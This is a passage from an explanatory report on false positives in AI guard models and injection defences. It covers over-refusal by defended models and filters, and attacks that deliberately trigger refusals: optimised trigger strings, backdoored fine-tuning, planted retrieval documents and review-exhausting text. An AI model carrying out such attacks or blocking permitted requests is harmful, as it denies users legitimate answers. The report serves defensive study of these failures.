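The AIME results were similar. Mistral's refusal rate on the second question rose from zero to 40% with StruQ and to 33% with SecAlign. But there were only 15 pairs, and no model answered any AIME problem correctly, so some of the missing answers may be due to the difficulty of the problems.

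Li and colleagues counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer, so a blank counted the same as an explicit refusal. They also found that Llama 3 with StruQ wrote much shorter replies than the undefended model. Many of the refusals may therefore be replies that stopped after the first answer, as would be expected from a model trained to ignore a final instruction. Either way, the user loses a harmless answer and may not be told why.

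The results for Llama 3 are harder to interpret than those for Mistral. The Llama prompt has the first question in the user's message and the second in a separate part labelled "input", which these defences reserve for untrusted data. A defended model is supposed to ignore instructions there. Leaving out an answer was still a mistake, because the developer's message asked for both, but the label may have caused it rather than the question's position. The Mistral prompt has both questions in one instruction, followed by a reminder to answer both. The rise from 1.1% to 89.6% with SecAlign is therefore the experiment's best evidence for position bias, the tendency to reject harmless text because it comes later in a prompt.

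The paper is also unclear about how the baselines were measured. In one place, it says that the undefended models received each question on its own, and in another that all models were tested both ways. If the baseline figures come from single questions, they don't show that the undefended models could handle two.

Li and colleagues largely settled this for Mistral by extending the experiment to 173 prompts of five MMLU questions each and comparing the undefended model with the StruQ version. The undefended model answered at a steady rate through all five questions. The StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply at the second question, and its accuracy fell further with each later question. Li and colleagues published the results only as a graph and did not run the test on Llama 3 or SecAlign.

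### Lost accuracy on exam subjects

Li and colleagues also claim that defended models do worse on topics missing from their training data. Llama 3's average accuracy across the three exams was 31.6% without a defence, 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign. Mistral's was 23.3%, 12.1% and 10.1%, respectively. The paper reports Llama 3's drop with SecAlign as 3.1 percentage points, but its averages give 9.2.

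This test measures wrong or missing answers, so it doesn't show directly that the models wrongly blocked anything. It also has no comparison group of equally difficult, harmless questions on familiar topics. The defended models would have to do better on those questions to show that unfamiliar topics are the problem. Fine-tuning may instead have made the models worse at everything.

The topic test's averages may not be separate evidence. According to the paper, the test presented questions one at a time, yet five of the six averages (all but Llama 3 with StruQ) are within 0.1 points of the mean accuracy in the joined-question experiment. If the figures come from the same runs, much of the apparent topic effect comes from second questions that the models never answered.

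The first questions in each pair are a fairer test, because the models answered nearly all of them. On MMLU, Llama 3's accuracy on first questions fell from 68% to 60% with StruQ and 55% with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from 45.5% to about 30% with either defence. The defences therefore caused some loss of accuracy that position can't explain, but these figures don't link that loss to topic.

The explanation based on topics has another weakness. Li and colleagues say the training data mostly concerns overriding instructions and manipulating separators. According to *Meta-SecAlign*, however, SecAlign takes both its tasks and its injected instructions from a general collection, which is why the examples include an omelette and yoga. The improved recipe in that paper uses the same kind of data and lost at most 2.7 points on any of eight tests of general knowledge, instruction following and agent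 work, so a model can evidently train on everyday examples and still do well on science exams.

Wang and colleagues have better evidence that models use the type of task as a shortcut. In their training data, tasks such as summarising, translating and checking grammar always came from the developer. When they swapped the developer's and the user's texts, the model's output hardly changed. In one case the developer had set a password check, but the model obeyed a user who asked for a grammar check, which is again a false negative. The clearest case of false positives linked to topic is still Shire and Kim's DeBERTa classifier, which made many errors on security and related subjects. But attacks closely resemble ordinary text on those subjects, so unfamiliarity probably didn't cause the errors.

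### Paraphrase, lists and storytelling

A researcher can test whether a guard model depends on wording by rewriting a text without changing its meaning and checking whether the verdict changes. A combined rate of changed verdicts does not show whether the model became more likely to block harmless text or to allow harmful text.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small language model to paraphrase chatbot replies, then tested six guard models on the paraphrases. They counted a reply as changed if even one of its paraphrases got the opposite verdict. Between 0.06% and 0.8% of the replies that a guard model had confidently rated safe changed to unsafe, while between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe changed to safe. Some of the latter rates, such as exactly 50% and 75%, suggest that few replies had been confidently rated unsafe. Even so, paraphrasing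 seems much more likely to make these guard models miss harm than block something harmless.

Their most striking example is nevertheless a false positive. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5, so it would have blocked a polite refusal. The two sentences have similar but not identical meanings. Only the second suggests that someone asked for something unsafe, and the word "unsafe" may have affected the score.

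Unusual styles caused more trouble. When Pinneri and Louizos rewrote the replies as legal prose, Shakespearean English, melodrama and pirate talk, Llama Guard 3 changed its verdict toward blocking on 6.5% of the confidently safe replies, and Granite Guardian did so on 18.9%. The researchers then trained both models on ordinary paraphrases to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores. On the unusual styles, the trained models changed fewer verdicts toward allowing but more toward blocking, with the latter rising to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 and 26.9% for Granite Guardian.

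Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured both kinds of error against human labels. They took 50 safe and 50 unsafe replies and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People who labelled the new versions agreed almost completely with the original labels. Four guard models then judged them:

| Guard model | False positive rate, original | As a list | As a story | Missed harm, original | As a list | As a story |
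|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 22% | 16% | 14% | 12% | 14% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 10% | 4% | 50% | 48% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 12% | 18% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 10% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Turning a reply into a list did not raise any model's false positive rate. Storytelling made three of the models more lenient toward both safe and unsafe replies. Only Llama Guard 3 became stricter, with three more false positives out of 50, which could be chance.

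Text placed around a request can also change the verdict. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, added harmless Wikipedia passages to nearly 6,800 harmful requests, as a service does when it looks up material before answering. On average, this changed 10.9% of the verdicts. About 72% of those changes were toward allowing the request, and adding just one passage produced most of the effect. The main test contains no harmless requests, so it can't measure a false positive rate.

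Layout also affects language models that grade the quality of answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five models chose the version with headings, bullets and bold type 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. The comparison used only 30 pairs of answers and two people. Because it tested judgments of quality rather than safety, it gives no reason to expect that a guard model would flag formatted text less often. Liu's tests of README files with and without mark-up suggest that some detectors flag it more often. Researchers seem not to have published similar controlled tests of how quotation marks, headings or capital letters affect safety filters.

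### The language of a request

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested whether the language of a user's request changes a guard model's verdict. They took 1,220 steps from AgentDojo sessions, each labelled safe or unsafe, and asked 19 guard models whether to allow the agent's next action. They translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the agent's actions and everything it had read unchanged. Any change in the verdict therefore had to come from the language of the request or from randomness in the guard model.

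To measure randomness in the models' verdicts, the researchers made a version that differed from the original only in its spaces. Some models still changed their verdicts surprisingly often: 12.7% of the time for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 6.1% for GLM 5.2. Without this control, the researchers could easily have mistaken those changes for an effect of wording.

The table shows a selection of results, with changes in percentage points.

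| Guard model | False positive rate, English | Change, German | Change, Turkish | Attacks caught, English | Change, German | Change, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +4.7 | +4.1 | 97.7% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| TS-Guard | 7.1% | +3.6 | +2.8 | 89.2% | −2.6 | −3.1 |
| ShieldAgent | 43.8% | −7.6 | −3.8 | 91.8% | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | −0.7 | −0.6 | 54.0% | −3.1 | −4.3 |
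| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.2% | −0.1 | +0.5 | 98.8% | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

TS-Guard, a model trained specifically to judge agents' actions, would block about 50% more harmless steps for a German speaker than for an English speaker. Nemotron 3.5 also became stricter. ShieldAgent, another specialised model, blocked fewer harmless steps, but still more than a third of them. Nemotron Nano mainly missed more attacks. The mid-sized open models tended to block more, and only small models clearly caught fewer attacks. Verdicts usually changed more often for Swahili and Amharic, which have less training text, than for German and French.

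Gemini 3.8 Flash was unaffected because it did not need the request. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request, the model gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. The agent's own record contained enough information to judge these actions. But when whether an action is acceptable depends on what the user wants, as with deleting a folder, a guard model that ignored the request would have to guess.

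Translation affected a few requests much more than the averages suggest. Translating a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris into Turkish raised the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Long requests with numbered tasks were often affected too. When one of these was translated into Swahili, the smallest Nemotron model went from blocking none of the 24 steps to blocking 62% of them. The numbering alone can't be the cause, because the English versions were numbered too, and translation reduced blocking for a few numbered requests. These rates include steps that were unsafe, so not every additional block was a false positive.

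One possible cause is a mismatch between languages. The agent often restated the request in English in its notes, and some guard models changed more verdicts on steps with such a restatement. Other models changed more verdicts when the translated request was the only statement of the task, possibly because the foreign language itself seemed suspicious. Demirkiran and Ernstberger noticed this pattern after the fact and did not test it separately.

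Rewording the request in English had much less effect. The tests included typing errors, a human paraphrase and four styles, including terse and elaborately polite. Compared with altering spaces, rewording increased the share of verdicts that changed by at most 1.4 percentage points in any general-purpose model. Politeness shifted the false positive rates of some small models, but not in a consistent direction. It lowered one Nemotron model's rate by 4.8 points and raised one Qwen model's rate by 3.0.

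A guard model can learn to treat a language as a sign of attack if most of its training examples in that language are harmful. This can happen when a developer translates attacks to catch people who switch languages but doesn't translate the harmless examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open guard model, is trained on both safe and unsafe text in all 46 of its languages to try to avoid this. Testing only attacks would not reveal the problem. *SEALGuard* (2025) reports that existing guard models are less effective at catching unsafe prompts in nine Southeast Asian languages than in English, but this doesn't show how they treat harmless prompts in those languages.

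### One question in three forms

Suppose an office worker wants to know whether she can delete last year's backup folder. The question might reach an AI system in any of these forms:

| Form | Text | What could cause an error |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Can I delete last year's backup folder? | the word "delete" |
| Quoted log | 09:14:07 user_381: "Can I delete last year's backup folder?" | the log format, or a question inside data |
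| Last item in a list | 1. Summarise my notes. 2. Suggest a title. 3. Can I delete last year's backup folder? | the position of the question |

A detector that treats "delete" as a trigger word could flag all three. If it flags only the log, the word can't be the whole reason. The time and user number make the text less predictable, which could trigger a perplexity filter. They also resemble the structured tool outputs that some detectors wrongly flag. The developer could test whether they matter by removing them and keeping the quoted question.

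The list is riskier if the main model has learned position bias. The model might summarise the notes, suggest a title and stop without answering the question. Moving the question to the top of the list would show whether its position was the cause, because the words and the numbered layout would stay the same.

A model trained with StruQ or SecAlign might also ignore the question in the log if the service passes the log as data. That is correct if the office worker wanted a count of the questions staff had sent to the help desk, but if she pasted the log to get an answer, the model has wrongly ignored a harmless request.

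## Triggering a filter on purpose to block others

Anyone who knows what text a filter wrongly flags can try to insert it into other people's requests so that the filter blocks them. An attacker who doesn't have a published string like Anthropic's must search for one, plant misleading text where a model will read it, or corrupt the examples a filter learns from. Earlier attacks on intrusion detectors and spam filters worked in similar ways.

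### Flooded alarms and poisoned spam filters

The crudest attack floods a detector with false alarms. At Axelsson's imagined site, which has two real intrusions a day, an intruder could send 10,000 harmless connections that match the detector's rules. The staff would have to find two real alarms among more than 10,000. The intruder only needs to be able to send traffic. But an attacker can block legitimate users only if the detector acts on its alarms instead of just raising them.

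By 2006, researchers were building filters that wrote their own signatures (patterns to block) when they detected a new worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, described how an attacker could make these filters block legitimate traffic. A blog summary, *Paper 4* (2007), explains that the weakness arises because the filter uses one method to detect suspicious traffic and another to write the signature, which is often the longest sequence of bytes that the suspicious examples share. An attacker can send several suspicious connections that all contain the same piece of ordinary traffic. The filter may then write a signature for that piece and block everyone who sends it.

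In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok argue that testing each new signature on a collection of normal traffic and discarding any that match does not work if normal traffic has certain common characteristics. They present two attacks that this test cannot stop. The test would also miss a signature made from the address of a page published today if the collection was recorded last month, because the collection wouldn't contain that address.

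Spam filters are a closer precedent because, like guard models, they learn from examples. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter trained on messages labelled spam or legitimate. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on the mail it receives, so an attacker can supply training data by sending e-mail.

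SpamBayes gives each word w a score based on how often it occurs in each kind of message. With N_S and N_H for the numbers of spam and legitimate messages, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) for the numbers that contain w,

score(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "plumbing" occurs in 50 legitimate messages and five spam ones. Its score is 0.09, so it counts as a sign of legitimate mail. An attacker then sends 101 messages that each contain an entire English dictionary. The filter learns them as spam, and the score of "plumbing" rises to 0.68. A word ten times as common in both kinds of mail also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.23. The attack therefore does most damage to the less common words that characterise a particular person's mail. (SpamBayes also moves the scores of rare words toward a neutral value,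 which this example leaves out.)

Nelson and colleagues found that 101 such messages, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, were enough to make the filter useless. Checking the labels would not have helped, because the attack messages were correctly labeled as spam. A limit on length might have exposed them, because when they made up 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the other mail combined.

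A more selective version of the attack blocks one message that the attacker expects. A contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid could send spam containing the rival's name, products and staff. The researchers tested this by adding 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target message, the filter classified 12 of 20 targets differently.

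One defence they tried measures how each message affects the filter and excludes from training any that make it much worse. This greatly reduced the damage from dictionary messages. It should be less effective against the contractor's spam, which has little effect on how the filter classifies any message except the bid.

### Who controls what in an attack on a guard model

Zhang and colleagues adapted both ideas to language models, triggering an already trained filter and corrupting a filter's training. In their study, a server runs the model and its filter, and the user's software wraps each request in a template, a fixed text stored in a configuration file. An attacker who changes the template can add the same string to every request, and the user may never see it.

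They consider four sets of attacker abilities:

| Attack | What the attacker can change | What the attacker can learn about the target |
|---|---|---|
| White-box prompt injection | the user's template | the filter's internal numbers |
| Black-box prompt injection | the user's template | only its replies |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | some of the model's training examples | nothing further needed |
| Poisoned fine-tuning with a backdoor | some training examples and the user's template | nothing further needed |

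"Prompt injection" has a broader meaning here than in the rest of the field. The attack succeeds if the added text makes the filter flag the request, and the text contains no instructions for the model.

The attacker could change a template by exploiting a flaw in the user's software or by offering a tampered template for download. Corrupting the training examples would take an insider, a dishonest fine-tuning service or a poisoned dataset that a developer downloads.

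### Searching for a string that blocks everything

The attacker wants a string that blocks as many harmless requests as possible, but a long or obviously harmful one would attract attention. Zhang and colleagues combine these aims in a single number, which a search program tries to minimise:

loss = B + w₁ × length² + w₂ × similarity

B is low when the filter is likely to flag varied harmless test requests with the string added. Length is the number of characters, and squaring it makes the penalty for a 60-character string four times that for a 30-character one. Similarity measures how close the string is in meaning to the openly harmful request the search starts from. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much blocking success the attacker will give up for a shorter or less recognisable string.

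The program repeatedly replaces or deletes parts of the harmful request, rejects versions that block too few test requests, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The final string is short and meaningless, so a filter that flags a harmless request because of it has produced a false positive.

The search worked very well when it had access to the filter's internal numbers. The table shows the share of harmless requests blocked for each position of the inserted string. The requests included general questions, programming, mathematics and logic. Vicuna is a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests, not a separate guard model.

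| Model | End of prompt | Start | Random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% |

The lower rates in the last column are not very reassuring, because a template is fixed and the attacker can choose the best position. The attack also succeeded less often as the user's own text got longer, so a string that works in a short chat request might be less reliable in a long web page or support ticket.

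Each version of Llama Guard was easier to trigger than the one before. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers have neglected deliberately triggered false positives. Another possible reason is that the later versions learned to recognise more kinds of harm and so react to smaller fragments of harmful text.

The attack works partly because of trigger words. When the researchers allowed only English words, many of the strings still contained alarming words in a meaningless order. When they also banned a list of toxic words, the success rate for strings placed at the end of the prompt fell from 96.3% to 81.3% for the first Llama Guard, but only from 98.8% to 97.6% for Llama Guard 3, with strings about nine characters longer. Removing obvious trigger words from incoming text would therefore not have protected the newer model.

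The attack is less practical than these rates suggest. An attacker who can edit a user's template could insert the openly harmful request, which blocks most of the user's requests even without the search. The search only makes the added text harder to notice. With the same access, the attacker could also delete the template or stop the software from running. Zhang and colleagues reply that their attack is stealthier than shutting the software down. This is plausible, since a user who gets a safety refusal is likely to blame the service before checking a configuration file. But that advantage matters mainly to an attacker who wants to cause trouble for a long time without being caught.

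### Attacks without access to the model

Companies usually keep the internal numbers of their commercial models secret. For these models, Zhang and colleagues used a search that changes whole words and checks only whether the target refuses. With Llama Guard 3 included for comparison, it blocked the following shares of harmless requests:

| Model | End of prompt | Start | Random place |
|---|---|---|---|
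| Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

This search still benefited from access to other models, because it took its replacement words from a list of words common in the white-box results. It also needs many queries to the target, which the operator might notice.

An attacker could avoid those queries by finding a string on an open model and using it on a closed one. Strings found on Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests to Llama Guard 2, a closely related model, and 54.8% of requests to Vicuna, but only 27.8% of requests to the first Llama Guard. On GPT-4o the rate was 0.7%, too low to be useful.

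Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that GPT-4o resisted because it reasons before answering and meaningless text interferes less with reasoning. GPT-4o is also not a reasoning model in the usual sense, since it does not work through a problem in a separate stage before it replies. Its size, its training or the difference between a chat model and a guard model could equally explain the result. To test the explanation, researchers could run the same model with reasoning on and off and count how many harmless requests it refuses each time.

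### The cost of the tested defences

Defences against jailbreaks often try to disrupt the attacker's string. Zhang and colleagues tested two. The first, random perturbation, changes parts of the prompt in the hope that a finely tuned string will stop working. The second, resilient optimisation, adds protective text, found through another search, to counteract attacks.

Both defences reduced the attack's success, at best to about 40%, but made the filter much less accurate. Resilient optimisation and one form of random perturbation lowered the share of harmful requests caught to below 30% and raised the false positive rate on ordinary requests above 10%. In a million requests of which 100 are harmful, a filter with those rates would catch at most 30 harmful requests and flag about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.03% of flagged requests would be harmful. Installing either defence would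 expose every user to wrongly blocked requests, whereas the attack affects one user.

A perplexity filter that refuses a request because of the added string still blocks the user, which is what the attacker wants. A useful defence has to remove the string and let the rest of the request through. The researchers recommend the simpler approach of protecting the user's software and, if many requests fail, inspecting what it sends. Someone who reads the full request has a good chance of finding the added text.

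### Altered images and newer guard models

Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024, and researchers do not seem to have published a comparable test of the text-only guard models released in 2026. The most recent evidence concerns guard models that check images and text together. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered harmless photographs in ways that people cannot see but that cause the models to flag the images.

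In their scenario, the attacker posts altered pictures of pets or landscapes online, and someone else downloads one and uploads it to an image editor. The attacker cannot know what that person will type, so the picture has to trigger the guard model whatever text comes with it. A picture tuned on a fixed set of sample prompts tends to fail with other prompts. Making the picture resemble one unsafe image in the guard model's internal representation is also unreliable, because the search copies details of that image instead of the features that unsafe images share.

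Shi and colleagues instead altered the picture so that its internal representation moved closer to those of many unsafe images at once. The altered pictures triggered four guard models 78% to 84% of the time when simulated users wrote their own prompts. By choosing which unsafe images to imitate, an attacker could also influence the reason given for the flag, so that a photograph of a dog might be marked as violent.

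This attack needs no access to the victim's computer, which makes it more practical than editing a template. But the researchers assumed that the attacker has the guard model's internal numbers, which is realistic only for open models. The attacker also has little control over who uses the picture, so a competitor might annoy a rival's customers at random but could hardly block a chosen person. Many websites also shrink or compress images, which could destroy the small changes the attack depends on.

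### Poisoned fine-tuning

Nelson and colleagues had to mislead a spam filter using correctly labelled spam. Fine-tuning a language model lets an attacker act more directly, because the training examples include the replies the model should give. In the simplest version of Zhang and colleagues' attack, each poisoned example pairs a harmless request with a refusal. They trained OpenAI's models through the company's ordinary fine-tuning service, using only ten examples.

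They also trained models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the training data, ordinary requests received normal answers, but requests preceded by a certain polite, unremarkable sentence received refusals. The attacker then had to get that sentence into the user's template.

| Model | Refusals after simple poisoning | Refusals with a backdoor and its trigger |
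|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 12.5% |

The backdoor increased refusals in both models, but it used 20 examples instead of ten, so the trigger may not account for the whole difference. GPT-4o again resisted the attack much better than GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues again attribute this to reasoning, although this attack changes the model itself instead of using a meaningless string to confuse it. GPT-4o may instead have learned less from so few examples.

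A developer would quickly find the simple version on GPT-3.5 by trying a few ordinary requests. A backdoor is harder to find because the model can pass that test and fail only for users whose templates contain the trigger. The trigger sentence looks harmless, so even someone who reads the template might not suspect it. However, it is difficult to get poisoned examples into the training data. A company that checks all its fine-tuning examples should notice the refusals to harmless requests that the attack depends on.

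### Planted documents that make a model refuse

An attacker needs much less access if the service gathers text from strangers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the service searches a collection of documents and gives the model the material most relevant to a question. If the collection includes a public wiki or forum, anyone can add a document and wait for the service to retrieve it.

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) used planted documents to stop a model from answering questions. They call a question jammed if the system answered it before they added the document but not afterwards. Their search program repeatedly sends the question to the target system while adjusting the document, and stops early if the reply contains "I don't know". A question can therefore count as jammed without a safety refusal, because the model may only say that it lacks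 the information.

Later attacks exploit safety training directly. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes MutedRAG, which plants an instruction to do something harmful so that the model refuses both the instruction and the user's question. WDoS plants a false safety warning and tells the model not to answer. Newer models often ignore such instructions, and prompt-injection detectors can find them.

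Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, therefore developed TabooRAG, which plants a document containing no instructions. The document looks like an official record or encyclopaedia article about the subject of the user's question, and falsely presents that subject as something the model should not discuss. In one example, the user asks a harmless question that calls for an identification, and an invented protective order makes answering look illegal.

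A language model writes the document and tests it on a stand-in system that the attacker controls, revising it until the stand-in both retrieves it and refuses to answer. The attacker then adds the document to the real system's collection without having queried that system. The attack averaged nine language model calls per question, compared with about 3,900 for the attack by Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov.

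The researchers compared the attacks on nine models, using 200 questions from each of three public datasets. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2. The figure in brackets is the success rate when the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard screens every new document before it enters the collection.

| Attack | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine Against the RAG* | 21.5% (5.0%) | 19.5% (4.6%) | 25.2% (6.5%) |
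| MutedRAG | 5.6% (0.0%) | 2.0% (2.0%) | 4.6% (3.1%) |
| WDoS | 25.0% (0.0%) | 8.5% (1.3%) | 87.7% (0.0%) |
| TabooRAG | 76.3% (73.1%) | 68.5% (67.8%) | 94.5% (76.0%) |

An attack can quickly become obsolete. MutedRAG blocked 74.8% of the Natural Questions with Llama 3 but only 5.6% with GPT-5.2. TabooRAG doesn't seem to depend on a weak model, since documents developed on the same small Llama model blocked 83.3% of the Natural Questions with GPT-5.2. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this to similarities in how companies train their models to refuse, so that text that makes one model more likely to refuse also affects the others. Most of TabooRAG's failures on GPT-5.2 occurred because the service didn't retrieve the document. The service retrieved 82.4% of the documents for Natural Questions and 70.6% for MS MARCO, so nearly every document that reached the model blocked the answer.

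These success rates count every failure to answer a question that the model had answered without the planted document. They therefore include replies in which the model said it could not answer, for instance because the documents disagreed. Those replies also deny the user an answer, but they are not safety refusals, so the rates are an upper limit on the false positives the attack causes, and the actual share could be considerably lower.

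The refusals also differ from those triggered by a single word or a meaningless string. If a court really had forbidden disclosure, a refusal might be reasonable. The model responded to the meaning of the planted document and treated it as true. To avoid the mistake, it would need some way to assess whether the source was credible, which training it to ignore surface features would not provide.

Screening the documents did little to help. They had about the same perplexity as genuine ones. A plausibility check barely reduced the attack's success rate, and a fake-news classifier lowered it from 76.3% to 53.7% on Natural Questions but hardly at all on MS MARCO. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced the success rate from 68.5% to 43.8% on MS MARCO and had almost no effect on the other two collections.

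Prompt Guard made the attack slightly more successful in some tests. When it screened every retrieved passage instead of only new documents, TabooRAG's success rate rose from 76.3% to 76.9% on Natural Questions and from 68.5% to 71.2% on MS MARCO. Li, Wang and colleagues sensibly attribute this to the detector sometimes discarding harmless passages that contained the answer while keeping the planted one. The detector's false positives thus helped the attacker cause a false positive in the main model.

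TabooRAG is practical against a narrow target. Someone who wants an assistant to stop answering questions about a product recall could guess the likely questions and write a document for each. Blocking everything a general assistant might be asked would take far too many documents. The attacker would also need permission to add text to a collection the assistant searches, and the documents would have to stay there until someone asked. A company that retrieves only from its own reviewed files would be much safer. The researchers ran all their experiments on test systems, so we do not know how long such documents would last on a moderated site.

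### Exhausting a guard model

An attacker can also deny service by slowing a guard model down, without making it flag anything. Many agents now wait for a language model to review each action before they carry it out, and that review may include a written analysis. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that makes this analysis much longer.

The planted text resembles the guard model's own instructions and adds extra risks and evidence to assess. The guard model analyzes these as part of its task. This made the analysis 13 to 63 times as long as usual on eight models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Six earlier methods, meant to distract a model with puzzles or strange strings, lengthened the analysis by at most 20%.

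In the most extreme case, one check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal. Other agents that shared the guard model had to wait about two minutes for their turn. The average slowdown for the same kind of attack was much smaller, about eightfold.

If a guard model is slow to allow a harmless action, the user loses time even though no false positive has occurred. The operator may limit review time to prevent such delays. Blocking every action that exceeds the limit makes harmless actions fail even though the guard model never judged them unsafe, but allowing those actions lets an attacker escape review by slowing it down.

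Zhou and colleagues tested both policies on an invented shopping website with hidden text in its pages. Without an attack, the agent completed five of ten tasks. Under attack, with a 30-second limit, it completed three tasks when late reviews led to a block, and 34 of its 55 actions did not go through. When late reviews led to approval, it completed six, including a purchase that the guard model had mostly not checked.

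The rise from five to six, one extra task out of ten, is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that the planted text also makes the guard model flag legitimate actions. Their test of a coding agent provides better evidence. The agent rated no actions as high-risk before the attack, but planted text in a project's files led it to rate some legitimate actions as medium or high risk. An attack meant to use up the guard model's time can therefore also cause ordinary false positives.

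This attack may be easiest to carry out against agents that read public web pages or code. The attacker only has to publish text where an agent will find it, without knowing the user's task or the guard model's internals. A prompt-injection detector gave the planted text a score below 0.001. Zhou and colleagues also claim that more capable guard models are more vulnerable because they follow the planted checklist more closely, but their results are mixed. On the shopping site, the text slowed GPT-4o mini by a factor of 27.6 but slowed DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by a factor of only 6.9.

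Guard models that give short verdicts are much harder to exhaust. ShieldAgent normally stops after about 170 tokens per check. To exhaust it, the researchers had to force it to continue past that point, which an attacker who can only plant text could not do. Llama Guard's verdict is also short, so an attacker has little to prolong. But its short verdicts did not protect it against the strings that Zhang and colleagues found.

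## False positives in deployed models

The harm a false positive does in a deployed model depends largely on how the service responds. It may end the reply, hand the request to a weaker model, or keep refusing until someone removes the flagged text. Anthropic's Claude models can respond in all these ways. In June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 with very broad filters, and users soon found harmless questions that triggered them. Over the following months, it was hard for outsiders to tell how often the filters were wrong.

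### What follows a flag

According to Anthropic's documentation, a program that uses Claude through the API can receive a refusal in three forms. When a classifier stops a reply, the program gets a successful response with the stop reason "refusal". When a request fails an input check, such as the one for copyright, the program gets an error code. When Claude declines, the program gets an ordinary text reply that isn't marked as a refusal. A developer who counts only one of these forms will underestimate how many users get no answer.

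Resending a refused request to the same model usually produces another refusal, and a flagged turn can keep causing refusals as long as it stays in the conversation. For example, a student whose passage about snake venom triggered the filter may be refused again when she asks for a synonym for "rapid". The developer can delete or reword the flagged turn, clear the conversation, or retry on a different Claude model, which the documentation now recommends.

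Anthropic's own apps automatically fall back to a less capable model when a filter blocks a request. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, published by Anthropic, describes this for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which came out after Fable 5. The app runs the blocked request on the weaker model in the same conversation, shows a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, which may trigger the filter again because the original request is still in the conversation. One false positive can therefore lower the quality of every later answer in a long conversation, although it counts as one fallback in the statistics. Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case the conversation pauses after a flag.

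Users sometimes pay for requests that a filter blocks by mistake. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before Claude has written anything if they are flagged for biology, work on advanced language models, or distillation (extracting Claude's abilities to train a competing model). Anthropic says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the filters and that these categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, which implies that the cybersecurity filter has a higher false positive rate. In every category, the user also pays for the weaker model's answer.

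### Agents and automated checks

The filters on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything Claude reads, including memory, search results, files and material from connected services, so text that the user never typed can trigger a flag. The risk is much greater for someone whose agent reads 300 documents than for someone who asks one question, because each document is another chance of a false flag. The flagged document may also stay in the agent's context and keep causing refusals, as Anthropic's test string did with the agent that wrote for Wikipedia.

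Refusals are especially risky in automated checks because they can look like success. Suppose a company has Claude review 1,000 code changes every night and approves each change if the review lists no problems. A refused review is empty or breaks off early, so it lists no problems, and the program approves the change. If the company submits the reviews as a batch, Anthropic's system returns the refused ones as "succeeded". In Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can end with the same stop reason as a completed one, and the field that normally gives the details of a refusal can be empty, so a program has to check both the stop reason and that field.

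When a model refuses to review a code change, the company should record the review as not done, never as passed, and send the change to another model or a person. Code that handles passwords or encryption is more likely to be refused because it contains the terms a cybersecurity filter reacts to, and it is also the code that most needs a review. Treating refusals as passes would let an attacker get a change approved by adding text that triggers the filter.

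Treating blocked reviews as failures is safer than treating them as passes, but it is still wrong because it attributes the filter's error to the programmer. If a fallback model does the review, the record should name that model, since a pass from a weaker reviewer is less reliable.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

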